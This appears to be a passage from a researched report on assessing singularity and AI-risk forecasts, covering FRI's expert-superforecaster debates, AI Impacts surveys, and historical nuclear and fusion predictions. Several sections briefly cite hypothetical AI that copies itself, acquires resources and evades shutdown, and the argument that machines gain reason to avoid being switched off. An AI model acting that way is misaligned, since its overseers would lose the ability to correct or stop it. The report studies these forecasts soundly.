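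| How do they treat time and probability? | Many calculate dates and probabilities, and some expect a sudden loss of control | Do the authors assume that growth is linear, exponential or dependent on circumstances? Do they present the risk as calculable? |
| Which material, institutional, economic and social conditions do they discuss? | Almost none | Do the authors discuss ownership, infrastructure and regulation? Do they or their organisations have an interest in drawing attention to AI? |

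The finding about conditions is the most important. Most authors wrote as if AI grew more capable by itself, without chips, data, investors or governments. The few exceptions included Thorstad, who discussed bottlenecks and physical limits, and Leggett, who compared an out-of-control AI to the market economy. If the finding is right, most of these papers lack the information an assessor would need to judge whether the futures they describe are plausible.

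The review has weaknesses. It supports its claim of "almost none" with quotations rather than a count. The reviewers accepted only papers that focused mainly on existential risk, so they would have excluded a study of chip supply. They acknowledge that critics seem to publish elsewhere. Their search terms did not include "singularity" or "superintelligence", so they could easily have missed optimistic papers about a singularity. They also say that Hanson and Yudkowsky both believed advanced AI depends on an unforeseeable new idea, but the two were debating each other, and Hanson expected many small innovations.

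The reviewers also conclude too much when they call the futures in these papers "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policy makers should prioritise. If an author doesn't mention electricity, the argument has a gap, but that gap is not evidence that the electricity will run out.

The review still describes those 81 papers accurately, but the best arguments for an intelligence explosion have changed in the two years since the search. Cunningham and colleagues, Ord, and Chan and colleagues all discuss material limits such as chips or the time a training run takes, so the complaint about material conditions no longer applies to the leading work. The complaint about politics is still largely valid, since the equations for self-improvement have no term for an export ban, a refused planning permit or a shareholder revolt. Repeating the search would only partly update the review,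 because Anthropic, for one, publishes many of its measurements itself, outside the journals in these databases.

### Interests on both sides

Bareis and colleagues argue that powerful companies promote AGI to raise their own value, and that some of them own the platforms where people discuss it. An assessor who starts from this argument will discount a company's forecast of rapid change. Another, who notices that academics with little to sell give some of the same warnings, will take the forecast seriously. Both may know the same facts about AI and still disagree because they trust different people.

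Sceptics have interests too. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, pointed out in 2018 that companies could profit from doubts about superintelligence, because a public that regards it as science fiction won't demand regulation. Tobacco companies had already used doubt successfully in this way.

Bareis and colleagues name the investor Marc Andreessen among the people whose ties to the American vice-president helped to move existential risk to the centre of policy. Yet Andreessen published an essay in 2023 dismissing the idea that AI will kill us, and he invests in companies that regulation would burden. Scholars of vision assessment have their own interests too, since governments that take their advice will need more of their research.

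Nearly everyone has an interest at stake, so an assessor learns most from people who speak against their own interests. Suppose again that you give a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true. If a company would admit it half the time when it is true and 10 per cent of the time when it is false, an admission should raise your estimate to about 36 per cent.

### How belief can bring a singularity closer

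Some predictions come partly true because people act on them. Nordmann points out that the computer industry used Moore's Law as a roadmap, which made the law self-fulfilling for some decades. A chip maker that expected its rivals to double the transistors on a chip within two years had to plan to do the same, and its suppliers had to have their equipment ready by then.

Belief in a singularity could work in a similar way. Suppose two companies each think that racing to build self-improving AI has a probability p of causing an intelligence explosion. An explosion would be worth 100 to the winner, racing costs 5, and two racers have an equal chance of winning. If its rival races, a company expects to gain 50p − 5 by racing too and nothing by holding back, so it will race if p is above 10 per cent. Neither company races if both put p at 3 per cent, but both race if they put it at 12 per cent,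 even if the true chance is 1 per cent. Once they race, they hire more researchers, buy more chips and give more of the research to AI systems, which raises the true chance. A company that also fears ruin if its rival wins will race at an even lower p.

Vinge's argument from rivalry works in the same way. But fear can also lead people to prevent what they expect, for example if governments respond to forecasts of an intelligence explosion by limiting the research. Dupuy and Grinbaum reject both forecasting and scenario analysis because, in their view, neither properly accounts for how predictions affect what people do. They propose instead what they call "prophecy", in which the forecaster includes people's reactions to the prediction in the prediction itself.

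Belief in a prediction can increase effort, but it can't make an impossible machine possible. American politicians funded nanotechnology with molecular manufacturing in mind, but nobody built an assembler. If r is well below the threshold for an explosion, rival AI companies will end up with larger data centres and better products, but no singularity. If r is above it, their rivalry could bring the date forward by years. An assessor who publishes an early date may then add to the pressure, because each company convinced by it will expect its rivals to hurry.

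## What studies of disagreeing experts have found

Experts disagree widely about when a singularity will happen, and whether one will happen at all. They may know different facts, in which case sharing information should reduce the disagreement. They may know the same facts but interpret them through different background models. Or they may disagree about the burden of proof, which determines what a person believes while the evidence is incomplete.

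The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American organisation, has tried to find out which by having people with opposite views argue with each other while it recorded their estimates. Its questions were mainly about catastrophe from AI rather than a singularity, but many bear on both.

### The 2022 tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues summarise the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave 0.38 per cent. For a broader category of catastrophe, the figures were 12 and 2.13 per cent. Although the tournament rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments, neither group persuaded the other much.

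The two groups' forecasts for the near future were often much closer than their forecasts of extinction, which differed eightfold. Experts expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035.

Critics blamed the format. Some thought the superforecasters had hardly encountered the arguments for AI risk, and others noticed that discussion declined over time or that few participants could argue well for the risk. FRI therefore ran a smaller, more intensive follow-up.

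### Eight weeks of argument

The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people. All 11 "sceptics" had put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and FRI expected them to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent.

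The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read the main arguments for AI risk and questioned specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and they tried to summarise each other's views.

The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

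| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even this slight convergence had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

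Misunderstanding does not explain the result either. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' case closely matched what the opponents wrote. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength. But the sceptics' views changed little after 80 hours in the study, which is hard to explain if they simply hadn't heard the case for concern.

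That result also helps in interpreting a newer survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which found that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who know least are also the least concerned. Ignorance may make people complacent, but it is equally possible that people who already worry about AI read more about safety. In the FRI project, sceptics did the reading and stayed sceptical, which favours the second explanation. Most of them were superforecasters, however, and machine-learning researchers might react differently.

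Adversarial collaborations in other fields rarely lead one side to adopt the other's view. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent that they had not, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

### How the project scored cruxes

Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and had participants spend about an hour on each of four. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

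FRI then calculated how much each person could expect to learn from the answer. Let p be the person's present probability of a catastrophe and q the probability of the crux event. Let p₁ be the probability of a catastrophe if the event happens, and p₀ the probability if it doesn't. The figures FRI gives fit this formula:

$$\text{VOI} = H(p) - \big[\,q\,H(p_1) + (1-q)\,H(p_0)\,\big], \qquad H(x) = -x\log_{10}x-(1-x)\log_{10}(1-x)$$

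VOI stands for "value of information", and H measures uncertainty. H is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50 per cent. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28 per cent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7 per cent. Her uncertainty is 0.217 now and will average 0.213 once she knows the answer. Learning the answer would therefore reduce her uncertainty by about 2 per cent on average, which would have made this one of the better cruxes in the project.

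A very low estimate limits how much anyone can expect to learn. At 0.1 per cent, total uncertainty is 0.0034, compared with 0.244 at 25 per cent. A person at 0.1 per cent also can't, without contradiction, expect more than a 10 per cent chance of moving above 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. The sceptics' low starting estimates therefore partly explain why they expected small changes, and those small changes don't prove that they were stubborn.

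A second score, the "value of discrimination", measures how much closer two people would be, on average, once they knew the answer to a question. One of the highest-scoring cruxes was whether METR, which measures time horizons, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5 per cent.

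Several popular topics made no difference to the median person's estimate of catastrophe in either group. These included whether American growth would average at least 4 per cent a year from 2023 to 2030, and whether AI would write leading apps and academic review articles by itself. A question labelled "AI writes AI", the closest on the list to recursive self-improvement, had some effect on the concerned group, whose median estimate was 30 per cent if the answer was yes and 21 per cent if it was no. A yes would only double the sceptics' median, to 0.21 per cent.

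Among the questions that would be answered by 2030, the highest-scoring one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would pay most attention to superforecasters. The concerned group would look to alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend. Its median estimate would be 6 per cent if at least three of five named researchers halved their own estimates, and 32 per cent if they didn't. The median sceptic's estimate would stay at 0.1 per cent after the same news. Deferring to informed colleagues can be sensible, since they may have learned something new. But if each group defers to different people, information that reaches both may convince only one.

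### Where the groups agreed

The sceptics also expected capable machines. They gave a slightly higher chance than the concerned group did to "powerful AI", defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive domains.

| Question | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% | 2% |
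| Evaluators find AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, by the end of 2030 | 25% | 1% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life miserable, within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The questions about growth and displacement come closest to a singularity, and the groups were far apart on both. The sceptics expected machines that could do almost all economically valuable thinking within the century. Many economic models predict explosive growth from such machines, yet the sceptics gave it only a 2 per cent chance before 2070. These forecasts can be consistent, since a person could expect powerful AI to arrive in 2090. But some sceptics gave reasons closer to the bottleneck argument, saying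 that machines would also need strong physical abilities and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people.

The concerned group and the sceptics nearly agreed about the chance of serious harm over the next thousand years. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) highlights this finding, which makes "sceptic" a misleading label. Much of the dispute is about how soon the harm would come. The concerned group put most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium.

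The groups did disagree about questions that will be settled by 2030, such as whether the American government would require tests of AI systems before release (80 against 10 per cent). On some technical questions, however, the sceptics expected slightly more progress. On a question about AI solving novel mathematical problems, they gave a 20 per cent chance and the concerned group gave 10 per cent. So different expectations of technical progress can't alone explain the disagreement over catastrophe.

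### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to worldviews that go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from an earlier case of a more intelligent species arriving, when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. Both groups drew on real history, but none of it includes a machine that can do research.

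The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. Concerned participants gave weight to theories with several steps, such as the claim that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Sceptics wanted demonstrations. If evaluators found the abilities described in the METR question, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

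These starting points resemble what statisticians call priors, the probabilities a person holds before seeing the evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with the same priors must have identical estimates if their estimates and their rationality are common knowledge among them. The FRI participants knew one another's estimates and still disagreed by a factor of more than 150. By Aumann's reasoning, they either had different priors or were not fully rational in his sense. Rosenberg and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and mention motivated thinking and worldviews that people find hard to put into words.

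Shared evidence can seem to drive people apart when they start from different priors. Suppose both groups see evidence they agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent should rise to about 1.2 per cent, and the concerned group's estimate of 20 per cent to about 71 per cent. The gap grows from about 20 to 70 percentage points, even though both groups have learned the same thing and reasoned correctly. To reach the 20 per cent at which the concerned group began, a sceptic would need evidence that is about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, rather than ten times.

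### What a group of 22 can tell us

FRI's team later published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Each side had 11 people, so the medians are rough, and the team could not reliably distinguish most cruxes by their scores. Most of the scores also come from forecasts made in ten minutes.

The selection of participants matters even more. FRI chose people whose views were far apart and left out everyone in the middle, so the study can't show how common either view is. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved concerned participants. Since the concerned group were all domain experts while most sceptics were superforecasters, their disagreement may reflect training rather than worldview. A group of sceptical AI engineers might have produced different cruxes.

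The central question was also much narrower than whether a singularity would occur. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 to cure disease and make everyone rich would put the risk of catastrophe near zero and count as a sceptic. Someone who expected AI to remain a tool but feared that terrorists would use it to build a weapon could count as concerned. We therefore can't infer from the estimates of 20 and 0.12 per cent how likely either group thought a singularity was.

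### Dates that depend on the question

A date for AGI can depend on a condition that readers miss. Suppose a group of experts puts the chance of AGI before 2100 at 70 per cent and, assuming it does arrive by then, gives 2060 as the median year. The chance of AGI by 2060 is then half of 70 per cent, or 35 per cent. A newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI in 2060" would give too early a date, because the group's estimated chance of AGI does not reach 50 per cent until after 2060.

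Asking forecasters what a panel will conclude can also hide large differences in their views of the future. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, which announced FRI's panel of AI experts, points out that for one set of scenarios FRI asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030. A forecaster who is sure that the panel will split 51 to 49 would answer 51 per cent for the more popular scenario. So would one who sees a 51 per cent chance that every panellist will choose that scenario and a 49 per cent chance that none will. The published average does not distinguish between these views.

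The largest known effect of wording appears in surveys by the research group AI Impacts. The group asks some researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when people could build machines to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. However, researchers asked about occupations give dates decades later than those asked about tasks.

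| When the organisers asked | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 (newest edition) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The newest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the edition that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The earlier rows show results from previous editions, including the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers. The forecast date for all tasks has moved 19 years closer since 2016, from 2061 to 2042. Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes the forecast 56 years later.

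The organisers say the reason for the gap is unclear. One plausible explanation is that "task" makes people think about what a machine can do, whereas "occupation" reminds them of employers, customers and laws. Specialists also read the occupation question this way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes it as requiring economic deployment, although AI Impacts' definition requires only that people could build the machines. If this explanation is right, the same researcher may reason like an advocate of rapid change when asked about tasks and like Narayanan when asked about occupations.

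Studies also differ in what they count as a catastrophe. In a study that MIT researchers published in June 2026, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The study counted losses of more than $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output, as a catastrophe. That low threshold helps explain why its forecasts sound far gloomier than even those of FRI's concerned group, who were forecasting to 2100.

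Experts even disagree about whether some of the events have already happened. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the answers. About 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, while 52 per cent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. About 26 per cent thought AI capable of recursive self-improvement existed, and 35 per cent placed it between three and 25 years away. The poll is small and may not be representative. Differing forecasts can't explain a disagreement about what exists today, so the respondents were probably applying the definitions differently, as writers on recursive self-improvement often do.

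### Who answers

The people who answer a survey may not resemble those who don't. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an influential early poll from 2012 and 2013, in which the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. Fisher and Severini object that only 31 per cent of those invited responded and that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences Müller and Bostrom had run. People who think AGI is a meaningless idea are also unlikely to answer a survey about when it will arrive. Müller and Bostrom had acknowledged this problem.

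The newest AI Impacts survey drew on a much wider population, but only 10 per cent of the 19,874 people invited replied. If 30 per cent of those invited expected AGI soon, and 20 per cent of that group replied but only 6 per cent of the others did, the overall response rate would be about 10 per cent and people who expected AGI soon would make up 59 per cent of respondents. In the 2023 edition, most groups that could be compared responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about traits such as seniority, but the beliefs of people who didn't reply are unknown.

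Bias can also run the other way. The AI Impacts team invited researchers who had published at leading academic venues, where frontier AI companies now publish less. Portfolio reports that the team thinks staff at these companies are probably under-represented. These staff have the best view of current systems, and they are also among those with the strongest interest in what the public believes about those systems.

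### Fisher and Severini's three questions

Fisher and Severini examined experts' arguments, rather than surveying their conclusions, and sorted them into two camps, each with a strong and a weak form.

| | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | AI will probably transform society, if trends continue and superintelligence is feasible (Bostrom) | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil) |
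| Sceptics | Long-range forecasting is legitimate, but transformationalists use the wrong model (Modis) | Nobody can usefully forecast so far ahead (the philosopher Margaret Boden) |

Like Kurzweil, weak sceptics such as Modis fit curves to history. They disagree with him about which curve to use, whereas Boden rejects curve-fitting.

Fisher and Severini think the camps disagree about whether non-biological intelligence is possible and whether we could recognise it, how far ahead we can sensibly predict technology, and whether technological growth will accelerate, continue steadily or stall. They argue that science can't prove the answers, so the dispute is philosophical rather than technical. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed his fears partly to being "mildly depressed".

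For the last question, they compare the growth of bottlenecks (B) with that of innovations (I). If bottlenecks grow faster, each advance takes more effort than the last, and progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth is steady. If innovations grow faster, each advance makes the next one easier, and the world moves toward a singularity. But B and I have no units, so nobody can say which is larger.

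FRI's results partly test this analysis. Both of FRI's groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90 per cent, so non-biological intelligence did not divide them, at least in the practical sense of what machines can do. Such a machine could transform an economy even if a philosopher denied that it was truly intelligent. The groups did disagree about the time frame, because the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future. They also disagreed about the trajectory, with estimates of 43 and 2 per cent for explosive growth.

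The weakness of the near-term cruxes gives some support to the claim that the dispute is not technical. If the experts disagreed mainly about what AI systems will be able to do by 2030, learning the answer should close much more than 5 per cent of the gap. But the project looked for cruxes only a few years ahead and may have missed the best ones. Technical evidence also mattered to both sides. The sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold after one alarming evaluation, and the concerned group would lower its median to 2 per cent if a solution to the alignment problem were widely accepted.

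Fisher and Severini are also too quick to infer "not open to scientific proof" from "not technical". Economists and historians can use data to study how long firms take to adopt a machine and how fast research gets harder. The number r in models of self-improvement plays roughly the same role for AI software as the comparison of B and I does for technology as a whole, and researchers have begun to estimate it. But they can't measure whether r will keep its value once machines do all the research. Assessors still have to rely on their background models for that question, and it is where Fisher and Severini's advice to consult historians and philosophers as well as engineers makes most sense.

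### Who has to prove what

Two people can also share all their evidence and still give different probabilities because each expects the other to prove the case. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You know that one side has a star and two do not, but you can't see the other three. From the same evidence, you might answer 1/6 if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, counting only the star you know about, and 4/6 if asked whether a star could come up, counting the three hidden sides as well.

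CSET calls the lower number "belief" and the higher one "plausibility". A sceptic who asks what evidence supports a singularity wants the belief figure, while an advocate who asks whether anyone can rule it out wants the plausibility figure. An assessor could report both, and the gap between them would show how much is unknown.

The FRI participants had a similar argument about which outcome needed more things to happen. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while the concerned group said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five independent conditions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being met. The probability of extinction is about 8 per cent if extinction requires all five, but about 92 per cent if survival does. The choice of default outcome can therefore affect the forecast more than any of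 the individual estimates.

Fisher and Severini put the heavier burden on transformationalists, who must defend an answer to all three of their questions. This is a good argument against certainty but a weaker one for dismissing the idea, because someone who gives each answer an independent 70 per cent chance of being right still gives a 34 per cent chance to all three being right. To get below 5 per cent with three equal chances, a sceptic would have to put each one below about 37 per cent, and would need reasons for doing so.

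How much the burden of proof matters in practice depends on the stakes. One of FRI's sceptics thought that a 1 per cent chance and a 25 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity were both "too damn high", and so called for the same policy.

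## How past assessments of radical inventions turned out

Each camp in the dispute over a singularity appeals to history, usually to inventions whose outcome everyone now knows. What people said beforehand is a better test. Advocates of rapid change often cite atomic energy, which seems to show that leading experts can be wrong about what is impossible.

### Rutherford and the lithium experiment

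On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago, and in 1945 American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Rutherford's claim was narrower than the story suggests. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him as dismissing anyone who thought we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Journalists soon dropped this condition. *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), called such expectations "the merest moonshine", and a cable printed in New Zealand in the Otago Daily Times, *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), reported Rutherford as saying that experiments had proved it.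 Nordmann complained that enthusiasts lose the "if" from their forecasts, and the same happened here to a sceptic's forecast. But Rutherford was not always so careful himself. A 1939 biography quotes him as telling the same meeting that we were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use.

Ernest Rutherford was right that the methods he had could not produce useful power. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy for single particles), but only about one proton in a hundred million caused one. With protons of a million electronvolts each, the process used about six million times as much energy as it released. Slower protons needed less energy but split even fewer atoms. Ernest Lawrence, who built accelerators in California, thought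 the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship". Nobody has ever built a power station that works this way, so an assessor who believed Lawrence would have been right to expect atomic power but wrong about how it would be achieved.

### Szilard's missing element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in London and soon began thinking about another mechanism. The neutron, discovered in Rutherford's laboratory the year before, has no electric charge, so atomic nuclei don't repel it. Szilard imagined an element that would split when a neutron hit it and release two more neutrons. Those could split two more atoms, and the reaction could continue without the experimenter supplying any neutrons after the first.

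If each atom that splits causes k more to split on average, the nth round has kⁿ splits. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Models of self-improving AI have a similar threshold. With k = 2, the eightieth round would have about 10²⁴ splits, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard had the right mechanism for a nuclear chain reaction but no suitable element. His first proposal to Rutherford relied on protons and alpha particles, which Rutherford knew would hit too few atoms, and Szilard later said he was thrown out of the office. He then favoured beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He applied for a patent in 1934 but failed to raise £2,000 to test every element. On 21 December 1938, after another candidate had failed, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent, according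 to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*.

That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces barium, an element little more than half as heavy. The uranium atoms were splitting, a process physicists soon called fission. Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium in 1934, but thought it had made new, heavier elements. That year, the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the uranium might be breaking apart, but almost nobody followed it up.

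Leading physicists disagreed about the prospects for nuclear energy even before fission was discovered. In 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau said that a reaction started by neutrons that released more neutrons would be enough to produce it. In January 1936 Rutherford said that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce slow ones in quantity using little energy. That same month Niels Bohr said that the goal of releasing nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned.

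A reasonable assessor in 1933 could have said that atoms contained enormous energy, that every known way of releasing it used far more energy than it produced, and that useful power was unlikely within ten years. This forecast would have been correct, because no reactor generated electricity until 1951. The assessor could also have named the discovery that would overturn the forecast, a reaction that produces more neutrons than it uses, and a government would have needed that information most.

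### From a 10 per cent chance to a date

Evidence of fission changed physicists' minds quickly. Robert Oppenheimer presented a proof that fission was impossible, saw the evidence on an oscilloscope a few hours later, and within minutes suggested that the reaction should release neutrons. He was soon talking about bombs. FRI's participants changed their estimates far less in eight weeks of argument, but they had no experiment that both sides would accept as decisive.

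A chain reaction would now be possible if fission released enough neutrons. Fermi, by then at Columbia University, called this a "remote possibility" and put it at 10 per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions, so they could have agreed on the probability and still disagreed about what to do.

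In March 1939, experiments in New York and Paris showed that uranium released about two neutrons for each one absorbed, according to *Leo Szilard*, a history by the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. The remaining doubts were mostly about engineering. Slow neutrons readily split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and Bohr said that separating enough for a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". Szilard thought a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aircraft. Meanwhile, the New York Times reporter William Laurence wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 could blow a hole 100 miles wide. A reasonable assessor that summer would have said that a bomb was physically possible but probably wouldn't be ready for the coming war, and that the danger of being wrong justified paying for more experiments.

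In spring 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235 instead of tons. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, records that American experiments that spring had not definitely proved that a chain reaction was possible in ordinary uranium, and were even further from disproving it.

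By 1941 official committees were willing to estimate when atomic bombs might arrive. A report by Britain's MAUD Committee, excerpted by the Nuclear Museum, estimated that material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, barring major unforeseen difficulties. That spring, physicist Arthur Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* had requested only six months of intensified American research. After the British report, according to OSTI, American officials ordered a new review of how much uranium a bomb would need and how destructive it would be. In November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) committee that conducted the review told the Academy's president that such weapons might dominate military action within a few years.

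The first test took place in July 1945, about a year and a half after MAUD's date, which is a small error for such an unfamiliar device. But MAUD was wrong about the method. The MAUD report dismissed plutonium and electromagnetic separation in favour of gaseous diffusion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, and electromagnetic separators helped to produce the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans came close to the date partly because they tried several methods at once. Bohr was nearly right about the effort, since the project employed more than 100,000 people, but he underestimated how much a government at war would spend.

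### Fusion, forecast too early

Experts made the opposite mistake about fusion power, which comes from joining light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. In 1920 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington suggested that fusion keeps the stars hot. Two years later the chemist Francis Aston calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic and back. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades.

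Seventy years later, no fusion power station supplies electricity. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, nearly a hundred times as much as the pellet released. Rutherford's accelerators had also used more energy than they released, by a far larger factor.

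In 1930 fusion would have looked more promising than fission, because it already worked in the stars, while nobody knew of a way to start a chain reaction. Yet the first fission reactor was working only four years after fission was discovered. Uranium splits at room temperature, whereas most fusion reactors would have to hold a gas at more than 100 million degrees. Assessors cannot predict how long a useful machine will take to build just from knowing that its mechanism works.

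### The cases people remember

People retell the story of Rutherford dismissing atomic power as "moonshine" because it makes a famous expert look foolish. They have less reason to remember sceptics who were right, such as anyone who doubted the early hopes for radium. In 1900 the chemist Henry Bolton wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps, and a few years later newspapers claimed that an ounce of it could drive a car around the world.

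Suppose a sceptic had predicted every January from 1900 to 1938 that nobody would release atomic energy on a large scale within ten years. The sceptic would have been right 36 times out of 39, but wrong in the last three years, when a warning would have been most useful. For this reason, the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) judges a forecast by whether it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it.

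### What the scored forecasts measure

Systematic studies reduce the problem of selective memory by scoring a whole set of forecasts. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, drew 81 statements about the year 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, with at least four grading each one. When graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view, giving extra weight to specialists. The average score was 0.76.

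Kott and Perconti compare this result with three earlier studies. Albright (2002) reviewed forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) checked 18 forecasts about mental health care 30 years after they were made. Fye and colleagues (2013) examined technology forecasts over several time spans.

| Study | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | A tested system, a product on sale or experimental use, in any developed country by 2020 | 76% |
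| Albright | The forecast was judged correct in 2000 | About 80% for computers and communications, below about 50% for other fields |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | The event happened, or failed to happen, as forecast | 72% (13 of 18) |
| Fye and colleagues, forecasts 11 or more years ahead | The event came close to the forecast year | 14% |

The gap between 76 and 14 per cent comes partly from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues allowed a predicted date to be wrong by up to 30 per cent of the interval between the forecast and that date. A forecast made in 1996 for 2020 would therefore succeed if the technology appeared between about 2013 and 2027. If it appeared in 2008, Fye and colleagues would count a failure, while Kott and Perconti would count a success.

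The grading in the military study was generous in other ways. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to grade. One statement they kept, from a 1996 report, predicted a stealthy cruise missile, which the US Air Force already had. The graders worked for an army that funds long-range research, and they judged two years early what would be available in 2020. The grading was harsh in one respect, because it treated "this may be possible if research succeeds" as "this will be available".

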